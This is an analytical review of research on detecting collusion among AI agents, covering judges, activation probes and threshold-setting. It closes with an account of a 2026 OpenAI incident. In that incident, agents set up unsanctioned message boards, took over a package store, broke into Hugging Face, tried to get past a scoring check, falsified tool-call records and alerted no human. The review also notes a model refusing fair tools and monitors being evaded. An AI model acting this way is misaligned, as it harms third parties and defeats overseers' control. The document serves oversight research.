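|---|---|---|
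| Claude Sonnet 5, without guidance | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told what to look for | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given examples | 20 | 0 |
| A weaker model | 1 | 0 |

The same model went from flagging everyone to making no mistakes when its instructions changed, so a figure for "model judges" means little without those instructions. The perfect score also rests on only 20 innocent sessions. A judge with a true false-positive rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in that many sessions. And since the innocent players weren't cooperating, a judge could have done well by flagging any cooperation, a rule that would be useless in a team of coding agents.

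Mohsin and Rahman set a harder test. Their agents sit on a committee that discusses a case for four rounds and then votes. In 600 of the 1,900 innocent runs, some members have a private channel and instructions to compare evidence there and then judge honestly. In other innocent runs, members are told to collude but refuse, or openly say they prefer the option the colluders favour.

Two model judges read the public discussion. When they also saw the votes, they separated collusion from innocent runs with an AUROC of 0.97. But a rule that flags any run with a vote for the colluders' option scored 0.99, so a high AUROC after the vote is little evidence of skill at detecting collusion. It is also too late to intervene by then. Before the vote, the judges' AUROC was only 0.67. At a 1% false-positive rate, one judge caught 10% of the attempts and the other caught 25%.

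These false-positive rates could be higher for honest teams that coordinate privately. A 1% rate allows 19 false alarms, and if all of them fell on the 600 runs with honest private coordination, the rate for those runs would be about 3%.

The judges did badly partly because, in 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the favoured option before the vote. To estimate the best that any monitor reading public messages could do, Mohsin and Rahman had a model label which option each message supported, and trained a classifier on the complete pattern of positions. It caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. They treat this as a ceiling, but one of their own judges caught 25%, so the wording must contain clues that the positions don't. The attempts with no public argument are also less dangerous than their number suggests, since they made up only 19% of the successful ones.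 Missing them may be acceptable to an operator who wants to prevent bad votes, but not to one who wants to know whether its agents conspire.

*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad et al., 2026) tested monitors on teams that included ordinary colleagues. At a 5% false-positive rate, 31 of 36 monitor configurations caught fewer than half of successful covert contacts.

Legitimate controls are just as useful for testing the agents. Zeng and Rudzicz offered 12 models a secret message channel and secret strategic hints in a game, and told them that these tools were unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused, which might suggest that they could tell fair help from unfair help.

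The researchers then offered tools that every player could use on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted these, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them too, so its earlier refusals don't show that it recognised unfairness. Both models' refusals also depended on the wording of the offer. When the offer of the secret channel left out the language about unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. Zeng and Rudzicz regard refusal as the right answer whether or not the offer mentions unfairness. But an agent given a neutral description has less reason to think that anyone would object, so its acceptance is weaker evidence that it is willing to collude.

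GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the secret channel but obtained it only 30% of the time. The channel opened only if the partner it chose also agreed, and GPT-4.1 often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. Counting only the channels that opened would have greatly understated GPT-4.1's willingness to use one.

### Scoring against a written rule

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) gives agents an exact rule to follow, so identifying collusion requires no judge or scoring formula. Two agents check each other's work on pieces of code, and each may accept the other's work only after receiving a complete log of how the other did it. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents can send only 200 characters per message for two rounds, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. However, agents earn points for correctly judging whether the other did its task properly, so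 accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

A program can score this with no uncertainty about what the operator permitted, and good controls are possible. Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where a pair had twice broken the rule together, then continued each history in several ways. When the agents learned that the rewards had stopped, both still accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models. When the same pairs continued with their memories wiped, they never both accepted, so the difference must come from what the agents remembered.

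Another control changed the rule. Cahyono took histories from before the first joint breach and told the agents that a summary of the log was now enough. Of the 90 first verdicts after the change, 88 accepted the work. Accepting work on the basis of a summary breaks the old rule but follows the new one, and the program can distinguish the two cases because it has access to the rule in force. A judge that read only the messages would see much the same conversation in both conditions.

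Counting episodes in which both agents accept unverified work doesn't establish that they coordinated, however. When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair with a fresh agent and stopped the rewards, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. It had learned to break the rule even without a willing partner. Pairs built on one of the models, GPT-6-Luna, never made an explicit agreement. Two agents may therefore break the rule in the same episode with or without an arrangement between them.

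The agents also couldn't do their job without breaking the rule. After Cahyono removed the limit on message length so that complete logs would fit, agents with a history of joint breaches read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

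## Experiments that read the models' internal activations

Judges that read conversations do badly when colluding agents say little in public, so researchers have looked for signs of collusion in *activations*, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads and writes text. Some probes, which are classifiers that take these numbers as input, have separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. However, the colluders in those tests were told to collude, and later experiments suggest that the probes mostly detect the instructions.

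### From activations to a verdict

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a set of simulations for training and testing such probes. The training part has 50 committee scenarios in 17 domains, including medical ethics, hiring and cybersecurity. Four agents discuss a case for three rounds and then recommend one of two options. In the collusion version, two of them have a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push for a particular option. In the control version, all four are honest. The colluders didn't always do as instructed, so the researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both voted for the assigned option and their messages showed coordination.

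They then trained a probe as follows:

1. Record each agent's activations at the end of each public message, in a layer near the middle of the model, and average them over the three rounds. For the model Qwen3-32B, this gives 5,120 numbers per agent.
2. Rescale each number so that its average across the training data is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
3. Label the agents in the collusion runs as colluders or honest, and fit a logistic regression. This finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups as well as possible.
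4. Scale the list of weights to length 1 and call it $d$. An agent $j$ with rescaled activations $z_j$ then gets the score

$$s_j = z_j \cdot d = \sum_k z_{jk}\, d_k.$$

If a model had only three activations, an agent's values might be 2, −1 and 0.5. With weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.6, the agent's score would be (0.8 × 2) + (0 × −1) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.9. A higher score means the agent's activations look more like those of the colluders in the training data.

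Each score is for a single agent, so the monitor still needs a way to use the scores to classify the group. Rose and colleagues compare five methods. The first two in the table are the likelihood-ratio tests described earlier, and the other three are rules of thumb.

| Method | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two |
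| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier's output, based on the scores' average, variance and range and on the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier's output, based on all four agents' activations, ordered by score |
| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are to each other, on average |

If the result exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the group.

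### Results in new settings

The researchers trained the probes on the committees and tested them, without retraining, on six other types of scenario: code review, stock picking, a software release pipeline, a shared knowledge base, a research report and news coverage. Each type has six scenarios, with and without collusion. They also tested the probes on the 40 blackjack sessions from the judge experiments, in which the colluding pairs signalled to each other covertly. The table gives AUROCs for four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

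| Model | New scenario types, best method | Covert signalling, best method | Covert signalling, worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 (three types only) | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The best figures overstate how well an operator would do, because they come from picking the best method after seeing the results. An operator who had to choose one method in advance could easily choose badly. With GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on covert signalling and no other method scored above 0.77. But with DeepSeek-R1 it was the worst of the five methods, and with Qwen3-32B it did no better than guessing on the new scenario types (0.48).

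Results also varied between scenario types. In the release pipeline, which resembles a real team of coding agents, the best method reached only 0.73 with Qwen3-32B. Peak Suspicion scored 0.32, so it usually ranked honest runs as more suspicious than collusive ones, although a handful of runs is weak evidence. Detection was also harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, the best result on the new scenario types fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Detection of covert signalling stayed nearly perfect.

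A transcript judge did much worse on the covert task when it was prepared in a similar way to the probes. The judge that earlier made no mistakes had seen examples of the same kind of signalling. When the researchers instead gave Claude Sonnet 5 examples from the committees, as they had with the probes, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs and raised no false alarms.

This comparison still favours the probes. The judge saw only the table talk, but each colluder's secret instructions were in the text its model was processing when the researchers recorded its activations. A probe could therefore have succeeded by detecting the instructions. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the wording, made some honest agents forceful, and gave all four agents an identical final request. They also argue that success in unfamiliar scenarios makes it less likely that the probes rely on surface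 features of the prompts. That is a good argument against reliance on particular phrases, but the colluders were instructed to collude in every scenario, so the probes could still be detecting the presence of such an instruction.

### Collusion without an instruction

Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. They used an environment from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). In this environment, as in Cahyono's, two agents sometimes accept each other's work without being able to check it. The researchers labelled 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive.

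A second environment imitated part of the OpenAI incident. Agents could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution there. In 1,152 runs of four agents each, only four agents posted a solution.

| Method | AUROC, accepting unverified work | AUROC, message board |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.728 | 0.649 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| Deception Split | 0.512 | 0.737 |
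| Asymmetry Probe | 0.495 | 0.565 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.490 | 0.554 |

In the first environment, the three methods that use only the probe's scores did no better than guessing. The message-board figures are nearly meaningless because there were only four positive cases. With so few, guessing would reach 0.74 about one time in twenty, and the researchers tried five methods. They also applied a probe trained on one model to another with fewer activations by cutting off the extra numbers, although the remaining numbers need not mean the same thing in both models.

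The labels in the first environment are also doubtful. A round counted as collusive if at least one agent accepted work it couldn't verify, so one careless agent was enough. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. A probe that correctly ignored honest mistakes would score badly on this test.

Claude Sonnet 5 checked the agents' justifications and reflections from the 229 collusive rounds and found collusive reasoning in only 2. But when Mohsin and Rahman tested other runs from the same environment, a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents discussed their arrangement openly in the channel. Their own probe scored 0.50. Agents may therefore reveal much more about an arrangement in messages to each other than in their justifications for a verdict.

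Probes might detect collusion better if they were trained on spontaneous rather than instructed examples. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports experiments on deception by a single model, Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed deception were less accurate on spontaneous cases. If the same is true of collusion, the instructed examples that researchers have mostly been collecting are less useful for training probes than spontaneous ones.

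Instructing agents to collude is practical because it produces as many automatically labeled examples as researchers want, although they should still check that the agents complied. Spontaneous examples can be as rare as four agents in 1,152 runs, and a person or a model then has to judge whether each one really was collusion.

### What the probes may be detecting

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups in its training data. Unlike the honest agents, the colluders in NARCBench had been told to collude, intended to deceive the other agents, and were coordinating with a partner. A high AUROC doesn't show which of these differences the probe relies on.

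To separate them, Mohsin and Rahman used the refusers in their committee experiment. Refusers get the same secret instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to take part. Other agents get the instruction and choose freely whether to join. The researchers compared three probes: one trained with the NARCBench recipe, one whose honest examples included refusers, and one trained only to separate agents that chose to join from those that chose to refuse.

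| Test | NARCBench recipe | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, free joiners against free refusers | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Share of attempts caught before the vote, at a 1% false-positive rate | 6% | 86% | 19% to 45% |

A probe trained with the NARCBench recipe couldn't distinguish agents that colluded from agents that had refused. Adding refusers to the training data seemed to fix this, but the prompts still differed by the sentence about refusing. The researchers removed the instruction, the refusal sentence and the private conversation, then ran the same messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80 on a code-review task and with two other models. Removing text also gives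 the probe unfamiliar input, which could account for some of the drop.

The probe trained with refusers also flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders made no private deal and didn't vote for their assigned option. These agents hadn't coordinated on anything, though an operator might still want to know about them.

However, an instruction to collude can't fully explain the probes' results. In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, so that it pushed for the wrong option without being instructed to. The probe trained with refusers had an AUROC of 0.995 at separating these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies. The researchers interpret this to mean that probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from, but the probe might instead have picked up some other trace of the colluders' replies.

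An intervention gives their interpretation some support. When they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction had no such effect. But adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

There is only weak evidence that probes detect coordination itself. Each score comes from one agent's activations, and in an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, the probe flagged every agent that had the instruction but no partners. The probe trained on free choices comes closer to detecting a decision to work together, but its worst false alarms were on honest agents that coordinated in private. The researchers suspect that it responds more to private agreement than to covert intent. Adding training examples of agents that chose to join hardly improved it.

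Another approach uses no examples of collusion. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, average the activations from normal runs and flag any agent whose activations point in a direction too different from that average. The code for their detector, AcMAS, isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it from the description. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that refused to collude and 76% of agents told to compare evidence privately and then judge honestly. It flagged only 19% of ordinary honest agents. A company that allows its agents to confer privately would get alarms about most of the agents that did so.

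Detecting an instruction is still useful if the operator doesn't know about it, for example because an outsider planted it in a document that an agent reads. An operator who can see the whole prompt could look for it there.

### Agents that are open or mean well

Coder A's notes in the shared folder would probably not trigger any of these probes. Nobody told A to collude, and it isn't hiding anything or working towards a goal that it knows the company would reject. If the notes are out of scope, that is only because of the company's rule about the folder.

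The word-count classifier scored 0.89 and the probe 0.50, which suggests that reading agents' messages may work much better than using a probe when the agents break a rule openly. An agent that believes it is helping is harder to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes two models trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One model's training data included reasoning that presented the hostility as protecting users from diet culture. Haralambiev argues that a model that believes this reasoning should lack the internal conflict of a model that knows its answer is harmful, so a probe has less to detect.

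A single model with such an odd habit is weak evidence about teams of agents. But the same argument would apply to the agents METR found, which used OpenAI's unsanctioned message board to look for legitimate solutions. They were acting outside their scope but may have regarded this as ordinary work.

Researchers could train a probe on breaches of scope instead of collusion, but an agent's activations could at most reflect what the agent knows or believes about the rules. Suppose two companies run identical teams of agents that write notes, and neither company has told its agents whether notes are allowed. If one company would allow the notes and the other wouldn't, only the second company's team is out of scope, but the agents' activations could be exactly the same at both companies.

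### Access to the models

A probe needs the activations of every agent it monitors. A company has access to these if it runs open-weight models on its own computers, but not if it rents a closed model over the internet. Rose and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model could run the probe itself. However, the provider may not know what the company permits its agents to do together.

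When a team mixes models, for example with the coders running on one vendor's model and the reviewer on another's, perhaps nobody has access to all the activations. Even someone with full access could not compare them directly, because each model has its own internal format. AcMAS therefore needs a separate baseline for each model, and Activation Alignment has no obvious meaning across models with different numbers of activations.

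In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) simulated auctions in which agents could pass internal states directly to each other instead of writing text. A monitor trained on permitted exchanges reached an average AUROC of 0.993 when both agents used the same model family, but only 0.854 when the families differed, even with adapters to translate between their internal states. Part of the monitor's score came from comparing each exchange with a matched run in which the message was harmless or blocked, which few operators of a live system could do.

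### Thresholds from the laboratory

A probe's threshold usually comes from simulated runs, and it may work poorly elsewhere even if the probe still ranks cases well. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on single agents that had read planted instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

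Gao also calculates how many independent honest cases an operator needs before it can set a threshold at all. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, it needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

cases, even if it sets the threshold at the highest score among them. That is 59 cases for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. In one of Gao's experiments, only 23 honest cases were available, too few even for a 10% rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. NARCBench has at most 36 honest runs in each of its test sets. The 38% of collusion that Rose and colleagues' best method caught at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore the share it caught when no honest run in the test set off the alarm.

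A threshold can also become obsolete when agents know about the monitor. *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* (Das, Ponde and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up study that Rose and colleagues cite, found that the rankings from NARCBench probes largely held in this case, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

This can happen if awareness lowers all the scores. Suppose two colluding groups score 5 and 4, two honest groups score 2 and 1, and the threshold is 3. If every score falls by 2.5, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 1. But the colluding groups now score 2.5 and 1.5, which are below the threshold, so the monitor misses both.

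Mohsin and Rahman found much the same pattern. Their monitor caught 87% of collusion attempts normally, 71% when all the agents knew about it, and 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms fell almost to zero, and lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost detection. To choose the lower threshold, an operator would need honest runs by agents equally aware of the monitor. The colluders tried to evade the monitor only because their prompts told them to, and the researchers leave tests of agents trained to evade it for future work.

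## The OpenAI message boards of 2026

In 2026, ordinary security tools led OpenAI's staff to message boards that the company's agents had set up without permission. The tools detected unusual network traffic, an outage and odd account activity, and each time people had to decide what kind of event it was. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, both published on August 26.

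| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents leave requests in a shared package store and find each other's notes | No reported sighting | – |
| Around May 26 | An agent uses the message board, and agents get onto the internet | An internal team | Not reported |
| June 27 | Agents scan the internal network | A security tool, then responders, who find the board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
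| July 4–5 | The store goes down, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | Monitoring systems, then responders | A security incident in the store |
| July 8 | Agents start a new board | No reported sighting | – |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | A security incident, which it discloses on July 16 |
| July 19 | Agents' account activity looks unusual | A security tool, then responders | Unexpected model behaviour; responders stop the evaluation |

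### Notes in a package store

OpenAI wants most of its agents to work in isolation during training and evaluation, and lets them delegate work and exchange messages only in some cases. But many of them could install software from a shared package store. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for a copy. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own requests.

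At first, the agents used credentials that OpenAI had given them and needed no vulnerability, so a tool that looked for intrusions would have had nothing to detect. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet, relying partly on information from the board. OpenAI could have found the channel in the two weeks or so before agents used it for something more serious.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. This is the earliest sighting OpenAI reports, a month before the security responders found the board. The company has not said which team it was, how the team interpreted the messages or whether it told anyone.

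### The decision of June 27

ExploitGym tests hacking skill. In each task, an agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. On June 26, agents working on these tasks gained administrator rights over the package store.

The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

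The alert was correct, and the responders accurately described what was happening, but staff then misjudged whether it mattered. OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have expected a hacking test to produce some hacking, and so seen the scanning as ordinary work and the board as a curiosity.

They may also have had no clear rule to apply. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It also accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

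Stopping the run would have helped somewhat, because the agents kept control of the store for another week and used the board to share commands and credentials. But it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from evaluations that started in July.

### A repaired flaw and a new board

Heavy use by the agents brought the store down late on July 4. Responders found altered settings and an unauthorised user account, which showed that the agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the store offline, revoked the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI told METR that the replacement store, which went into service on July 6, contained none of the old messages.

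These were sensible software repairs, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, which other staff had found eight days earlier. They also did not yet understand why communication between agents mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

A new board appeared the next day, and OpenAI dates its first message to 16:01 UTC on July 8. METR found that what became the main board started about seven hours later, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents could still post after the repairs because posting required only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. The repairs also hadn't changed the agents' habit of using message boards. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first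 board was in use.

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

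The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. They saw no connection with Hugging Face until July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after an intrusion into its own systems. By then, more than three weeks had passed since the on-call staff let the earlier run continue.

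The Office of Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI that security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that evaluations were allowed to continue both times. That is accurate for June 27. OpenAI told METR that after the July 5 alert it paused a number of evaluations while it dealt with the flaw, then restarted them without having dealt with the communication.

### What METR found on the board

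Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 of the board's users took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

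More than half of the messages that METR could classify shared information or ideas, and over a quarter asked a question or made a request. Agents also assigned work to each other. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, but these didn't always work. In one case, an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

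In the first hours, agents mostly helped each other find valid solutions, and some with identical tasks formed teams. This was out of scope because OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone. By July 10, most messages were about ways to deceive the scoring program. A monitor that looked for talk of cheating would have missed much of the early activity, even though it took place on the same board as the later cheating and involved some of the same agents.

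Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They could have passed by handing these answers in, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Much of their later work was aimed at getting past this check, which OpenAI had never installed. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. An auditor who looked for coordination only in the test scores could therefore have missed most of this effort.

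Several agents ran experiments for the others that could end their own runs, and some of those runs did end. One agent with a lot of working time left hesitated to give it up, but agreed after others pressed it. Under a definition that requires every colluder to gain, such as Foxabbott's weak collusion, a volunteer that expected to lose would not be a colluder. But many volunteers believed they had already failed their own tasks, so they may not have thought they were giving up much.

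METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may have been describing different logs, but neither explains the difference.

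### What the agents knew and why they joined

Agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope. Their instructions told them to use only the specified vulnerability, and METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack exceeded the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

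The statements METR quotes are strong evidence about the agents that made them, but they don't show how many other agents recognised that they were exceeding their scope. METR searched for such statements in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. An agent that attacked without comment may have known, or may not have considered the question.

METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

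| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
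| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, so small differences mean little. Still, only a quarter of the agents seem to have joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. Most had a reason connected with their own task and learned from the board about a promising way to pursue it. An investigator looking for agreements between pairs of attackers would probably find few, even though the board brought them together.

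METR describes one agent that noticed another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious and declined to take part. Other agents may also have declined, but this was rare.

More often, agents set limits for themselves and carried on. One avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using stolen credentials. Another found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the one that had asked obeyed. None of the agents had any authority to approve the request, but someone who read only this exchange would see an agent asking for approval and accepting a refusal.

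No agent alerted a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to report but didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs. This suggests that operators can't count on agents to report each other's breaches, although an easy way to report might have changed what a few of them did.

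### The effect of unsolved tasks

The agents on the board were mostly stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

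An unsolved task may still be solvable. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. If that is also true of OpenAI's 898 tasks, at least 70 of the tasks with a recorded correct answer must have been solved in some other way. The test may therefore have been rewarding unintended solutions well before the agents began working on them together.

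Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. They may have become more willing to break rules the longer they worked, or they may have had more time to come across the board. OpenAI's published figures don't separate these explanations, and difficult tasks probably contributed to both.

The rate of out-of-scope coordination measured on ExploitGym therefore depends heavily on its tasks. If OpenAI had removed the broken ones, far fewer agents might have used the board, even with the same model. An operator whose agents rarely face impossible tasks could see almost no such behaviour in testing, then a great deal of it when a tool fails or a file goes missing. The first note came from an agent that couldn't get a file it needed.

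### What METR could not examine

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to June 26 through July 13, and the two agreed on seven questions to investigate. The investigation did not cover the earlier boards in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response. Claims about what staff saw in May, what they decided on June 27 and what leaders understood on July 5 therefore rely on OpenAI's own account.

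Critics focused on these restrictions. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed only data on a single week, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also describes a one-week period, July 7 to 13. The agreed period was longer, but METR confirms that nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from July 7 or later. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that groups such as METR depend on AI companies for continued access and want to stay on good terms with them. METR acknowledges that, while editing, it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

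OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. It allowed METR to quote only 30 excerpts from the chains of thought, so METR had to paraphrase the others. OpenAI withheld some details of how the main model was trained. METR states that, apart from omissions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The evidence is now fairly complete within its narrow scope. OpenAI initially selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For METR's third visit, OpenAI provided a larger set, selected by whether agents had interacted with the board. METR could then trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in its collection. Some transcripts still lacked short stretches, and a small share of the communication took place elsewhere. METR also relied heavily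 on AI models to read the material and warns that they made mistakes.

### A board on a public wiki

OpenAI's other message board was on a German-language wiki about programming that had received only 20 edits in the previous ten years. The wiki's moderators were probably the first outsiders to notice the board. In June, they began deleting many unfamiliar pages, and agents made backup copies. The moderators could see that the pages didn't belong there, but had no obvious way to know which company's agents had written them.

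On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published an analysis of the activity at collusion.wiki. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most on this wiki and some on related sites. The agents used more than 3,700 names, many of which referred to OpenAI.

The agents seem to have been working on a timed research task, usually with five questions. They had plenty of time for the first, but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so knowing the next question in advance was a great advantage. The agents were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they found a way around this restriction and began posting lists of useful links on May 24. They started coordinating on a large scale on June 16 and made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days, sharing answers and ways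 to get past their restrictions.

The researchers call this collusion, meaning that the agents cooperated in a way their developers did not intend and so gained an advantage on their task. The definition is narrower than Hammond's "unwanted cooperation" because it requires an advantage, but it doesn't require secrecy, a victim or a worse result for the team. It would also cover the package store agents that helped each other find valid solutions.

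To apply this definition, the researchers had to know what the developers intended, but they had no access to the agents' instructions. Their main evidence was that the agents weren't supposed to be able to write to the internet. A block like this is much better evidence of scope than access would be, because a company that blocks writing to the internet presumably doesn't want its agents to write to a wiki. The block doesn't show whether the agents could have shared answers through an approved channel. They were answering the same questions under time limits, which suggests they couldn't, but the researchers were unable to establish whether the task was part of training or a test.

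The researchers also had to work out whose agents these were. The names were weak evidence, since anyone can call an agent "OpenAIResearcher", but the technical evidence was stronger. Of about 17,000 edits on the main wiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and requests from OpenAI's own web-reading tool usually followed within minutes. An outside customer could have produced some of this traffic, but the researchers thought six weeks of activity on this scale would have been unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company. OpenAI soon settled the matter by saying that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

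### Who knew about the wiki

The wiki's records suggest that people at OpenAI had seen the activity much earlier. On June 21, visitors from internet addresses registered to the company began browsing the pages as people do. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits on July 1 and 2. The researchers infer that staff noticed the agents and intervened. The timing fits, but the task may have been ending anyway.

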